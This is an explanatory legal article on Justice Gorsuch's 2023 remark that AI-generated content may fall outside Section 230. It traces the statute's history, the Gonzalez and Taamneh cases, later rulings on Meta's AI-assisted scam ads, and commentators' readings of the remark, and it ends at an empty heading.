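# Justice Gorsuch's remark on generative AI in Gonzalez v. Google

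## Section 230 and the dispute in Gonzalez v. Google

*Gonzalez v. Google* was a lawsuit about YouTube's recommendations of terrorist videos. In February 2023, the case gave the US Supreme Court its first chance to interpret Section 230, the 1996 statute that shields online services from liability for what other people post on them. At the oral argument on 21 February, Justice Neil Gorsuch remarked that artificial intelligence now generates poetry and polemics, and his reasoning assumed that Section 230 does not protect such content. The Court disposed of the case in May without interpreting the statute, so the remark never became law, but commentators still treat it as a sign of how the justices might rule on chatbots. Gorsuch contrasted generating such material with "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content," a phrase adapted from one of the statute's definitions. He also criticized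 a test that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, had built on those definitions.

### The statute and the case that prompted it

The Congressional Research Service describes Section 230 as an immunity for publishing another person's content online. The section appears in the U.S. Code under the heading *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. Its core is one sentence, subsection (c)(1), under which no "provider or user of an interactive computer service" may be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that comes from "another information content provider." The word "publisher" draws on older libel law, under which a newspaper that prints a libelous letter can be liable even though a reader wrote it. A newsstand that sells the paper generally isn't liable unless it had reason to know what was inside. In the early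 1990s it was unclear whether an online service was more like the newspaper or the newsstand.

In October 1994, someone posted anonymous messages on "Money Talk," a bulletin board about stocks on the online service Prodigy, accusing the Long Island brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud. The firm sued Prodigy for $200 million. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), Justice Stuart Ain of the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court, granted the firm partial summary judgment. As Kovaka (1995) explained in *MediaLawLetter June 1995*, Ain held that because Prodigy had chosen to exercise editorial control over its boards, the court had to treat the company as if it had originated the postings. Whether the statements were false and whether Prodigy had been careless were left for trial, but the case never reached one. Stratton Oakmont agreed to drop the suit in late October 1995 and promised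 not to oppose Prodigy's efforts to have the ruling overturned, according to the RCFP's *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (1995).

The ruling gave online services a reason not to moderate. Ain likened Prodigy to a newspaper because it had deleted some messages for offensiveness and "bad taste." He distinguished its competitor CompuServe, which had escaped liability in a 1991 case because it had no opportunity to review the publication in question before it went online. A service that removed some posts was therefore responsible for any it missed, but it could avoid liability by not reviewing posts at all. Prodigy was receiving more than 60,000 postings a day and could not read them all. It told the court that, if forced to choose, it would stop deleting messages.

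Congress enacted Section 230 in February 1996, and the conference report listed overruling *Stratton Oakmont* as one of the section's specific purposes. A companion provision, (c)(2), protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. But (c)(1) is much broader than the problem that prompted it. It covers "any information" that others supply, whether or not the service moderates, and is not limited to defamation. The few exceptions include federal criminal law, intellectual property and, since 2018, certain claims over sex trafficking.

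### How the definitions fit together

Everything in (c)(1) depends on who supplied the information, and for that one has to go to the definitions in subsection (f).

An *interactive computer service*, under (f)(2), is any "information service, system, or access software provider" that gives multiple users access to a computer server. Courts read this definition broadly, and an ordinary website qualifies. An *information content provider*, under (f)(3), is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online. The two categories overlap. A newspaper's website is a service for its readers' comments and a content provider for its own articles, so it can have immunity for the comments but not for the articles. The words "in whole or in part" allow two parties to be responsible for the same material, so a website cannot keep its protection merely by showing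 that a user also helped create it.

Section 230(f)(4) defines an *access software provider* as anyone who supplies software or tools that "filter, screen, allow, or disallow content," that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content," or that do other things such as display, search, organize or translate it. Since (f)(2) counts access software providers among the interactive computer services, a company that does these things to other people's content is in the class that Congress chose to protect. It would be strange if the same acts also made the company a creator of that content under (f)(3), causing it to lose the protection.

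That inference is attractive but not conclusive. Eric Schnapper, who argued the Gonzalez family's case, contested it in the transcript of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gonzalez v. Google LLC* (2023). He pointed out that the verbs in (f)(4) define only one of the three kinds of service that (f)(2) lists. He argued that Congress had in mind companies like CompuServe and Prodigy, which sold customers diskettes of software in 1996, and that YouTube is an "information service" or a "system" to which the list of verbs does not apply. He is right about the grammar, but on his reading a company that sold filtering software would have a clearer claim to protection than a website that did its own filtering, and it is hard to see why Congress would have wanted that.

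### The family's lawsuit

On 13 November 2015 three ISIS gunmen fired on diners at a Paris café and killed Nohemi Gonzalez, a 23-year-old American who was studying in the city. Her father, Reynaldo, sued Google, Twitter and Facebook the following June. By April 2017 other relatives had joined the suit, and Google, which owns YouTube, was the only defendant left. The family relied on the Antiterrorism Act, which lets US nationals recover triple damages for injuries from international terrorism. A 2016 amendment extended the act to those who aid and abet an attack by "knowingly providing substantial assistance."

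Judge Morgan Christen set out the family's allegations in the Ninth Circuit's *Gonzalez v. Google LLC* (2021). According to the family, ISIS used YouTube to recruit, threaten and plan. They said one of the café gunmen had appeared in an ISIS recruitment video in 2014, and two of the twelve Paris attackers had posted links to such videos on social media. Their main theory was that Google had recommended ISIS videos to people likely to want them, through algorithms that matched videos to users based on viewing history. They also alleged that Google had approved ISIS videos for advertising and shared the proceeds with the people who posted them.

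The trial court dismissed the suit. It held that Section 230 barred every claim except those about shared advertising revenue, which failed because they lacked a plausible causal link to the killing.

On appeal, the family argued that Section 230 did not apply to terrorism claims, because it exempts federal criminal law and the Antiterrorism Act lets private plaintiffs sue over conduct that is also criminal. The Ninth Circuit confined that exemption to prosecutions. The family also denied that they were treating Google as a publisher. They said they were enforcing a duty not to support terrorists, the same duty that would stop a retailer from supplying ISIS with fertilizer or knives. Christen replied that the support they were complaining about was publication.

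The remaining question was who had created the content. The family conceded that ISIS had made the videos, but argued that Google had contributed the "mosaics" in which it delivered them, pairing each video with selected advertisements and other videos. Christen rejected this argument, relying on precedents about "neutral tools."

### Where the neutral tools test came from

The phrase comes from the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008), not from the text of Section 230. The case concerned a website that matched people renting out rooms with people looking for one. The site required subscribers to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and to choose from drop-down menus the kinds of people they would live with. It used the answers to decide which listings each subscriber could see. Two fair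 housing groups sued the site, alleging discrimination.

Chief Judge Alex Kozinski, writing for eight of the eleven judges, held that the site had no immunity for the questions, the profiles it built from the answers, or the search system that used them. Users had supplied the answers, but the site had helped to "develop" them. Kozinski recognized that a loose reading of that word could eliminate the immunity entirely, since nearly everything a website does develops content in some sense. He therefore limited it to "materially contributing" to the content's "alleged unlawfulness."

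In Kozinski's examples, an ordinary search engine keeps its protection when someone types "white roommate" into it, because it has provided only neutral tools. An editor keeps protection when correcting a user's spelling, but loses it by deleting the word "not" from a sentence saying that someone did not steal a painting, because that edit creates the libel. Roommates.com itself kept its immunity for a blank "Additional Comments" box, where some subscribers wrote racial preferences, because the site had not told them what to write. Kozinski also used the idea to explain *Carafano* (2003), an earlier ruling in which the court had protected a dating site after a prankster created a false profile of an actress.

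Judge Margaret McKeown, joined by two colleagues in a partial dissent, complained that the majority had rewritten the definition of a content provider and left websites unsure where immunity ended. In *Roommates.com Denied 230 Immunity by Ninth Circuit En Banc (With My Comments)* (2008), the legal scholar Eric Goldman remarked on how often the majority relied on the term "neutral tools" and suspected that an unspoken preference for the Fair Housing Act had distorted its reading of Section 230.

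For Kozinski, a tool was neutral if the website did nothing with it to encourage or require illegality. Over the next decade, the word also came to mean treating all content alike. In *Dyroff* (2019), the Ninth Circuit protected a message board whose algorithms had recommended discussion groups to users, one of whom died after buying heroin laced with fentanyl from someone he met there. The court said the recommendations were tools for communicating other people's content, not content themselves. Christen relied on *Dyroff* in *Gonzalez* and added that YouTube's algorithms did not treat ISIS videos differently from any others. The two senses often coincide, but a system can handle all its material by the same rule and still produce something new. At the 2023 argument, Gorsuch criticized the test for not accounting for this possibility.

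Christen denied holding that "machine-learning algorithms can never produce content within the meaning of Section 230." She said only that using content-neutral algorithms, "without more," did not expose a website to liability for what third parties post. In her view, YouTube's system was more sophisticated than a search engine but worked on the same principle, selecting other people's content in response to what users did.

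The Ninth Circuit therefore affirmed the dismissal. It agreed that Section 230 did not bar the claims about payments to ISIS, since they did not depend on what any video contained, but found that the family had not adequately pleaded them under the Antiterrorism Act. Judge Marsha Berzon joined Christen's opinion because precedent bound her, but urged the full court to reconsider whether immunity should extend to algorithmic recommendations. Judge Ronald Gould dissented on that point. In January 2022 the court declined to rehear the case.

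### What the Supreme Court agreed to decide

The family's lawyers, Altman, Weininger and colleagues, asked in their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* whether Section 230(c)(1) protects services that "make targeted recommendations" of other people's information, or only services performing "traditional editorial functions" such as deciding whether to display or withdraw it. They counted nine appeals judges who had faced the question in three cases. Five thought the statute protected recommendations, three thought it did not, and Christen held only that *Dyroff* controlled. Brookings, in *The Supreme Court and social media platform liability*, noted that the platforms had won all three cases, so there was no conflict between circuits, which is the usual reason for the Supreme Court to take a case. The petition argued that this was partly luck. If the Ninth Circuit had decided *Gonzalez* before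 *Dyroff*, the view of Berzon and Gould would have become the law of the circuit, and Google would have been the one asking for review.

The justices took *Gonzalez* on 3 October 2022, together with *Twitter v. Taamneh*, which they heard a day after it. *Taamneh* arose from an ISIS gunman's attack on an Istanbul nightclub on 1 January 2017. The trial judge had dismissed the suit without reaching Section 230, and the Ninth Circuit had revived it in the same 2021 opinion that decided *Gonzalez*. According to the NAAG's *Supreme Court Report* (2022), Twitter's petition was conditional, and the Court granted it after agreeing to hear *Gonzalez*. The questions in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2022) concerned the terrorism statute itself. One was whether a company that offers the same service to everyone "knowingly" gives terrorists substantial assistance merely because it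 could have done more to keep them off. Section 230 is a defense, so a defendant needs it only if there is a valid claim to answer. A ruling for Twitter could therefore let the justices avoid the harder question in *Gonzalez*, and Law360 reported in May 2023 that they had avoided it.

The litigation was about videos that ISIS made and YouTube's algorithms recommended to users, not about generative AI, meaning software that produces new text or images on request. But by the time of the argument, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT was almost three months old, and earlier that month Microsoft had announced a new version of its Bing search engine and Google a chatbot called Bard, both of which answered queries in prose. In their first demonstrations, Bard got a fact about astronomy wrong and Bing invented a company's financial results. Five days before the argument, Robertson asked in *The Supreme Court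 could be about to decide the legal fate of AI search*, published in The Verge, what *Gonzalez* might mean for such products. Robertson suggested that an engine that only reworded someone else's statement might keep its immunity, while one that made up a falsehood would have a weak claim to immunity under any version of Section 230. Jeff Kosseff, a law professor who has written a history of the statute, told Robertson that whatever the justices decided might have to last another 27 years, and saw "a real danger in making a rule that's very specific to 2023 technology."

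## What courts have decided since

The Supreme Court decided both terrorism cases on 18 May 2023 without ruling on Section 230. It therefore neither endorsed nor rejected Gorsuch's distinction between generating content and merely picking, choosing, analyzing or digesting it. The closest rulings since have come from trial judges in California, in lawsuits over fraudulent advertisements that Meta's software allegedly helped to write. Their results appear largely consistent with his distinction, though the judges relied on older Ninth Circuit law.

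### How the Court avoided Section 230

In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for a unanimous Court that the platforms had not aided and abetted the Istanbul nightclub attack. The Antiterrorism Act does not define aiding and abetting, so the Court looked to *Halberstam v. Welch*, an appeals court decision that Congress had named as the framework. *Halberstam* has three requirements: someone the defendant helped must have committed a wrongful act, the defendant must have been generally aware of playing a role in something illegal, and the defendant must have knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong. According to the Court's official syllabus, the victim's family met the first two but not the third, which calls for "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing."

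The family mostly complained about what the companies had failed to do. The companies had opened their services to everyone, their algorithms had matched ISIS material to interested users as they matched all other content, and they had removed too little of that material. Thomas held that a claim based on inaction needs a strong showing of both assistance and knowledge. The family had not alleged that ISIS planned the attack on the platforms or got special treatment there. Thomas described the companies' relationship with ISIS as "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent," as Howe reported in *Supreme Court rules Twitter not liable for ISIS content*. That reasoning would do little to help a company whose own software had written the offending text.

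The Court decided *Gonzalez* in a three-page unsigned opinion. The family's lawyers had conceded that their allegations were materially identical to those in *Taamneh*, according to Covington's *The US Supreme Court Punts on Section 230 in Gonzalez v. Google* (2023). Their only distinct claim, that Google had shared advertising revenue with ISIS, had already failed in the Ninth Circuit, and they had not asked the justices to revive it. The Court concluded that "much (if not all)" of the complaint seemed to fail, so it did not need to address Section 230.

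The Supreme Court vacated (canceled) the Ninth Circuit's judgment and sent the case back for reconsideration in light of *Taamneh*. This left the status of the Ninth Circuit's 2021 opinion uncertain. Goldman (2024), in *What Happened to Gonzalez v. Google After the SCOTUS Decision?*, assumed that the order had eliminated the holding that Section 230 did not cover the revenue-sharing claims, but he did not know whether other courts would still follow it. The order did not affect *Dyroff*, a separate 2019 case that protected algorithmic recommendations.

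The courts did not revisit Section 230 on remand. The Ninth Circuit returned the case to the trial court in a one-sentence order on 3 July 2023 (*Gonzalez v. Google*). With their terrorism claims gone, the family proposed new claims in February 2024, for negligence and under a provision of the French civil code that makes people liable for damage caused by their fault. The judge found no basis for a federal court to hear these claims, because the negligence claim did not necessarily raise a question of federal law and several plaintiffs were Californians, which ruled out jurisdiction based on the parties being from different states. She closed the case in July 2024, eight years after it began. Goldman expected the family to appeal.

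### Why a question from the bench binds no court

A Supreme Court decision binds lower courts through its judgment and the reasoning a majority adopts in an opinion. At oral argument, the justices speak only for themselves. They often test positions they do not hold, and they can change their minds before they vote.

In the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), Meta pointed out that the court's earlier opinions had sometimes called Section 230 an "immunity from suit." Judge Jacqueline Nguyen answered that the phrase was not binding because no earlier panel had decided whether it was correct. She quoted the principle that cases set no precedent "for matters that are simply assumed." If that is true of statements in the court's own opinions, it is more obviously true of an assumption in a justice's question. A lower court may still find Gorsuch's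 reasoning persuasive, as it might a law review article, but it is free to ignore it.

### What Gorsuch has joined since

Gorsuch returned to Section 230 in July 2024, when the Court refused to hear *Doe v. Snap*. A science teacher had groomed a 15-year-old boy, sending him explicit material on Snapchat. The boy sued the company for negligent design, alleging that the app encouraged minors to lie about their age and that its self-deleting messages helped adults prey on them. The lower courts held that Section 230 barred the claims, and the full Fifth Circuit voted eight to seven not to reconsider.

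Thomas (2024), joined only by Gorsuch, dissented from the Court's refusal to hear *Doe v. Snap, Inc*. He argued that lower courts have stretched platforms' narrow protection from liability for other people's content to cover the platforms' own misconduct. He did not mention AI. He also wrote that the Court had been "unable to reach" Section 230 in *Gonzalez* because the claims would have failed anyway. This is a little too strong, since the Ninth Circuit had decided the Section 230 question first in the same case and the justices could have done the same.

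Part of the dissent concerns an apparent contradiction. Platforms claim that arranging users' posts is their own speech when they invoke the First Amendment, but deny being the speaker when they invoke Section 230. Reid's *SCOTUS Passes on 230 Review in Doe v. Snap* traces this argument to Gorsuch's questions to Paul Clement, the lawyer for the trade group NetChoice, at a hearing on state content moderation laws. Reid thinks Gorsuch conflated two kinds of speech. A platform's decisions about what to carry may be its own expression, but the posts are still the expression of the users who wrote them. That seems right as a reading of (c)(1), which covers only information that someone else provides. But when a chatbot composes the text, it is much less clear who that someone else would be.

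The dissent is good evidence that Gorsuch wants a narrower Section 230. It is weaker evidence of his views on generative AI, and it had no legal effect. Goldman's *Justice Thomas Hates on Section 230. Again* calls Thomas's earlier separate writings on the statute "non-precedential," and this dissent is non-precedential too. It takes four justices to accept a case, and only two publicly objected to turning this one away. In 2025 the Court declined three more cases in which the Ninth Circuit had discussed Section 230: *Doe v. Grindr*, *Estate of Bride v. Yolo* and *Children's Health Defense v. Meta*. A refusal to hear a case is not a ruling on its merits.

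### When AI helps write the advertisement

Andrew Forrest, an Australian billionaire, learned in 2019 that Facebook advertisements were using his name and likeness to promote fraudulent investments, including in cryptocurrency. He sued Meta, Facebook's owner, in a California state court in 2021. The court dismissed his complaint in 2022, mainly because of Section 230. After he amended it, Meta moved the case to federal court, where Judge P. Casey Pitts ruled in June 2024 that part of it could proceed.

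Forrest alleged that scammers supplied basic material and that Meta's software determined what the finished advertisements looked like, mixing and matching images, text and audio and using generative AI to optimize the results for the people likely to respond. Pitts acknowledged that the complaint did not explain clearly how this worked. But Section 230 is an affirmative defense, so the defendant has to establish it. To win at that early stage, Meta had to show from Forrest's own allegations that other people alone had provided the advertisements, or at least that its contributions had nothing to do with what made them unlawful. Pitts held that it had not. Goldman, in *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads*, objected that the complaint's vagueness should have counted against Forrest. He thought the case resembled *Goddard v. Google*, an older decision in which Section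 230 protected Google even though it had allegedly made suggestions to scam advertisers.

The allegations in *Bouck v. Meta* were more detailed. The plaintiffs had lost money on shares in China Liberal Education Holdings, a Chinese penny stock, after clicking on Facebook and Instagram advertisements that led to WhatsApp groups, where scammers talked them into buying. One set of advertisements, in at least 86 variations, featured Savita Subramanian, a well-known market analyst at Bank of America. The ruling, quoted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026), describes three Meta tools. Flexible Format selected images and layouts, and Dynamic Creative recombined the advertiser's images, video and text. Advantage+ Creative used generative AI to alter images and write new versions of the text.

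Meta argued that these were neutral tools and that the scammers had provided everything objectionable. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg rejected this on 24 March 2026. He pointed to a Reuters journalist's test, which asked Advantage+ Creative for an advertisement about making 10% a week. The tool used the journalist's words and added its own, including a promise of "steady weekly income with our proven system." Seeborg accepted that the software would not have produced the *Bouck* advertisements without the scammers' prompting, "but that language is still the creation of Meta." He therefore found it plausible that Meta had created some of the false statements itself.

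Both rulings came on motions to dismiss, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so neither judge found that Meta's AI had in fact written a fraudulent statement. The law firm Katten noted in its *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) that *Bouck* does not bind other courts and warned that the Ninth Circuit might never endorse it.

On the same day, Seeborg dismissed a very similar lawsuit. John Suddeth, an investment professional in Florida, complained that scammers had put his name, photograph and invented quotations into advertisements for another Chinese stock, Pheton Holdings, which lost about 90% of its value in minutes in July 2025. He and his fellow plaintiffs alleged that Meta's machine-learning systems had targeted and promoted the advertisements, but not that Meta had helped to make them. They argued that amplifying a false message in this way amounted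 to developing it.

Judge Seeborg of the Northern District of California called this theory "nothing more than an averment of facilitation" in *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026). He reasoned that the scammers alone had chosen to impersonate Suddeth and that Meta's tools were "content neutral on their own." He relied on *Dyroff* and on *Doe v. Grindr*, in which the Ninth Circuit protected a dating app whose matching features connected an underage boy with men who assaulted him. Seeborg held that Section 230 barred most of the claims and that the rest were inadequately pleaded, but he gave the plaintiffs 21 days to amend their complaint.

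### How far the rulings match Gorsuch's line

The two March decisions are about as close as real cases have come to testing the distinction. Both involved AI, and Seeborg sorted them by whether the AI had produced some of the fraudulent material or had only chosen who would see it. Gorsuch would presumably have done the same.

There is no sign that Gorsuch influenced the outcome, however. *Suddeth* cites neither him nor *Gonzalez*, and the published extracts from *Bouck* do not mention him. Seeborg relied on the definition of an information content provider and the material contribution test in *Roommates.com*. Gorsuch started from the verbs in the definition of an access software provider, and he criticized the neutral tools test that Seeborg later applied.

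The two approaches can give different answers. Suppose Meta's AI adds a generated beach scene behind a scammer's false promise. On Gorsuch's premise, the picture falls outside Section 230 because the software generated it. Under *Roommates.com*, Meta would probably keep its protection for the promise, because the beach did not make it false. Gorsuch might well agree about the promise, since the scammer wrote it. But *Forrest*, as Seeborg read it, is harder on platforms than Gorsuch's remark was. Dynamic Creative rearranges material that the advertiser has supplied, which sounds like the picking and organizing that Congress listed in the statute. Yet Seeborg counted it among the tools that might have taken away Meta's protection, and he read *Forrest* as holding that optimizing an advertisement's appearance to attract clicks was enough to do so.

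### What became of the cases

The *Bouck* plaintiffs' victory lasted less than three months. Meta moved to dismiss again, arguing that the theory the plaintiffs had used to overcome its Section 230 defense meant their lawsuit was barred. If Meta had helped write false statements that led people to buy shares, this was a securities fraud case, and the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act, a 1998 federal law, bars class actions of that kind under state law. Seeborg agreed in *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), a Northern District of California order of 11 June. The plaintiffs argued that the false statements had not been material to their decision to buy, but he reasoned that if so, their claims failed on the merits.

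Goldman, in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, doubted that the plaintiffs would sue again under federal securities law, which has demanding pleading rules. Another judge followed Seeborg in July and dismissed two more penny-stock cases against Meta, *Daigneau* and *Irving*. Mealey's *Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta* (2026) reported in August that investors in two related cases, apparently the same two, had appealed. The appeals mainly concern the securities statute, so the Ninth Circuit may not need to consider Section 230 even if Meta offers it as another reason to uphold the dismissals.

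*Forrest* has lasted longer and may produce evidence about what the AI did. On 10 August 2026 Pitts sanctioned Meta for failing to preserve data about how it had optimized the advertisements. He wrote that any reasonable social media company would have known that such optimization tools were central to whether Section 230 applied. Where complete delivery records are missing, the court will presume that every optimization Meta's system created for an advertisement appeared in a version that users saw. Pitts found gross negligence but no intent to cause harm, according to AFP's *US judge rules Meta hid evidence in Australian tycoon fake ad case*. The presumption helps Forrest show that Meta altered the advertisements, but it does not settle whether the alterations contributed to the fraud.

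### Why the chatbot question is slow to reach an appeals court

Chatbot lawsuits seem better suited to testing Gorsuch's premise, but a court rules on an affirmative defense such as Section 230 only if the defendant raises it. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot. The company's motion to dismiss relied on the First Amendment, not Section 230. The judge let most of the case proceed in May 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 without a ruling on the statute. Defamation suits such as those against Google by Wolf River Electric, a solar company, and the activist Robby Starbuck could present the issue more directly, because they allege that Google's AI made up the damaging statements. But a court can rule for the defendant without interpreting Section 230 if the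 plaintiff fails to prove fault or another element of defamation.

In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit made early appellate rulings even less likely. *California v. Meta* arose from thousands of lawsuits alleging that Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behavior in young people. The trial judge had held that Section 230 barred some of the claims but not others, and Meta appealed immediately. A party must normally wait for a final judgment before appealing. EPIC, a privacy group, explained that litigants could otherwise drag out a case by appealing each decision. Meta invoked a narrow exception for rulings that conclusively settle an important question, separate from the merits, that an appeals court could not effectively review later.

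Nguyen held that Meta met none of these conditions, mainly because Section 230 is a defense to liability and does not confer a right to avoid trial. Meta had pointed to the words "no cause of action may be brought" in subsection (e)(3), but she read that provision as only overriding inconsistent state law. She noted that Congress knows how to say so when it wants to spare someone a trial, and cited an antitrust statute that expressly protects defendants from the cost and burden of one. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

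Cope (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, argued that smaller services will now have to pay for long lawsuits that Section 230 ultimately bars, and will take down more of their users' speech to avoid them. The ruling also affects generative AI cases. If a trial judge dismisses a whole case because Section 230 protects a chatbot, the plaintiff can appeal immediately, as the Gonzalez family did. Under the ruling, a company denied that protection must usually wait for a final judgment to appeal, and it may settle or win on other grounds before then. The trial judge can permit an earlier appeal, but the judge in the addiction litigation refused when Meta asked for one at a previous stage.

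Decisions that agree with Gorsuch will therefore probably take longer to reach the Ninth Circuit than decisions that disagree with him. Forrest sued Meta in 2021, and five years later they were still disputing the evidence.

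## How commentators have read the remark

Commentators usually quote five short sentences from the remark. In the first two, Gorsuch said that AI generates poetry and polemics, and that this goes beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content." The third was "And that is not protected," and the fourth was "Let's assume that's right." In the fifth, he asked what to do about recommendations, the subject of the case. Without the last two sentences, the remark looks like a statement of law.

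### The first reports

Christopher Hutton's *AI chatbots aren’t protected by Section 230, Gorsuch says*, posted by the Washington Examiner on the evening of the argument, was among the earliest reports. His opening sentence was as unqualified as the headline, stating that according to Gorsuch, laws protecting expression on online platforms "do not apply" to ChatGPT and similar software. Further down, Hutton quoted all five sentences of the remark, which show that Gorsuch had only assumed this, not declared it.

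A week later, Oremus and Lima (2023) took more care in the Washington Post newsletter *AI chatbots may have a liability problem*. They wrote that Gorsuch had "posited" that the protections might not apply, and they called his suggestion "a hypothesis, not settled law." They kept "Let's assume that's right" but cut the question about recommendations, so the Examiner, despite its headline, printed more of what he said. ZDNET's *ChatGPT's latest challenger*, which relayed Will Oremus's earlier Post coverage of the remark, gave the full quotation and used the verb "suggested." Even "hypothesis" is slightly inaccurate, because people usually put forward a hypothesis to test it, and Gorsuch assumed this one so that he could get to recommendations.

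Other writers were less precise. Matt Perault, a former Facebook policy official who ran a technology policy center at the University of North Carolina, published *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT* in Lawfare the day after the argument. Perault (2023) quoted all five sentences but introduced them by writing that Gorsuch had "stated" that large language models would probably not be protected. In June, the Washington Examiner's *Hawley and Blumenthal introduce bill to exclude AI from Section 230 protections* left out the assumption and said Gorsuch had said the provision "does not apply to AI." That is also too broad, because YouTube's recommendation system is AI too, and Gorsuch had treated whether Section 230 protects it as the open question. GZERO Media, in a 2024 article, ended the quotation at "that is not protected." Lawfare's introduction to a podcast on the subject understated the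 remark by saying Gorsuch had asked whether Section 230 applies to a model like ChatGPT, when his only question in the commonly quoted sentences was about recommendations.

### Whether a chatbot creates its answers

Perault is one of the few writers who used the remark to support a legal argument, though his argument doesn't depend on it. He started from the words "in whole or in part" in the definition of an information content provider. He found it hard to imagine a court deciding that a language model had no part in developing a text it drafted at a user's request, or a summary it wrote of search results. Twitter, by contrast, does not draft its users' tweets. He allowed that the same model might keep its protection in a product where it only ranked search results or chose which passages to highlight.

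This draws the line roughly where Gorsuch did, but Perault did not welcome the result. He expected that if any user's prompt could lead to a lawsuit, companies would restrict what their models could be used for and startups would stay out of the market. He preferred that Congress grant a narrow immunity, which might expire after two years, while researchers studied what the models produced and what harm it did.

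Jess Miers replied on 17 March 2023 in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools*. She was then legal advocacy counsel at the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that receives funding from Google, Apple and Amazon. She mentioned Gorsuch's questions only as the occasion for the debate. She argued that ChatGPT is "entirely driven by third-party input," meaning the web pages in its training data and the prompts that users type.

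Miers relied on rulings about search engines for her argument about the training data. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, a man complained that a Google result for his name wrongly suggested he had been involved in a case about indecency with a child. The Sixth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Google, even though Google's software had assembled the snippet automatically. A trial court had also protected search terms that Google suggested through autocomplete. Miers argued that ChatGPT similarly transforms what others have published. In her argument about the prompts, she compared the chatbot to the blank "Additional Comments" box for which Roommates.com had kept its immunity.

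The search engine comparison is the weaker of the two. In *O'Kroley*, as the Congressional Research Service explained, Google's software had made changes such as removing spaces and altering the font. The words still came from someone else's page. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, answered the broader point in *Large Libel Models?* (2023), arguing that rearranging existing words can still produce a new libel. The name of an honest accountant and the word "embezzled" may each appear on thousands of web pages without anyone having put them together. If a chatbot puts them together, nobody else has provided the accusation. A Daily Journal article similarly argued that the "remix" defense should fail if the plaintiff can prove the false information had never existed in any form.

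Miers conceded some of this almost at once. When a reader asked in the comments about a model that reached a conclusion found nowhere on the internet, she replied that remixing "isn't the strongest" argument and that it was better to argue that the user who writes the prompt creates the content. That argument works if the user asks for a story in which a named neighbor is a thief, because the user has supplied the accusation. It doesn't work if the user only asks who the neighbor is, unlike the Roommates.com subscribers, who wrote their comments themselves. Even for the first prompt, the argument is less secure since the court in *Bouck* treated the wording that Meta's software added to scammers' prompts as Meta's own.

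In the case of the innocent question, neither the user nor any website owner wrote the libel. If Section 230 also protected the company, Volokh warned, that would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone." Elizabeth Nolan Brown's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) quotes him and also shows that Miers has changed her mind. Miers, now a law professor at the University of Akron, told Brown that chatbots "don't merely 'remix' third-party content" and that their providers at least partly create the output, which puts them outside Section 230.

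She emphasizes the control that developers have over what their systems express, while Gorsuch asked only whether the output went beyond selecting and digesting content. She still finds it hard to justify liability when a user deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards, and she thinks generative AI will eventually need an immunity of its own. According to Hiroki, she also warned a panel that a blanket rule against protecting AI could affect the ranking, sorting and editing that websites have long done with other people's content. Even so, her change of mind is better evidence for Gorsuch's premise than his remark is, because she had worked through the case law and started from the opposite view.

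The opposite view persists. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (2026) summarized the scholar Arias's argument that a generative AI platform cannot count as a speaker because all its content originally comes from third parties. She wants policymakers, not courts, to lead in deciding how Section 230 applies.

### The statute's authors and Congress's researchers

Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230 as members of the House of Representatives, filed a brief supporting Google in *Gonzalez*. They told the Court that YouTube's recommendations were the "direct descendants" of the ways websites selected content in the 1990s. But they said the law does not protect AI chatbots, as Lima reported in March 2023 in *AI chatbots won’t enjoy tech’s legal shield, Section 230 authors say*. Cox repeated this view in a Marketplace interview, *Section 230 co-author says the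 law doesn’t protect AI chatbots* (2023). That September, Wyden and Cox (2023) wrote in Fortune that the law does not protect anyone who creates content even in part, and that applications such as ChatGPT "by definition, create content."

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI reported that Gorsuch had "suggested the same thing" as the law's two authors, though he assumed the conclusion and they argued for it. Like his remark, their opinion doesn't bind a court. They gave it 27 years after the law passed, about a technology that no one in the 1996 Congress had in mind when voting. Its value lies in its argument from the law's text, which is essentially Perault's.

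The Congressional Research Service, which gives Congress nonpartisan advice, considered the question in December 2023. Its lawyers, Peter Benson and Valerie Brannon, mentioned "comments at a Supreme Court oral argument" on the issue but did not name Gorsuch. They made no general prediction. They observed that a model can invent claims that appear nowhere in its training data, and compared this to *FTC v. Accusearch*, in which a website lost its immunity because it had paid researchers to obtain confidential telephone records. But a model also picks each word by the same statistical process whatever the subject, which some scholars think makes it a neutral tool. Benson and Brannon added that a court could avoid the neutral tools test by finding that the AI provider had created the output, which is close to Gorsuch's approach.

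They expected the answer to vary with the product and the legal claim, and quoted the scholars Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, who place generative AI on "something like a spectrum" from a search engine that retrieves to a "creative engine." This variation makes it hard to draw a general rule from the remark. Gorsuch's examples, poetry and polemics, are at the creative end. They do not make clear how he would treat a chatbot that answers a question by quoting a newspaper, which is closer to a search engine.

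### The 2023 bill

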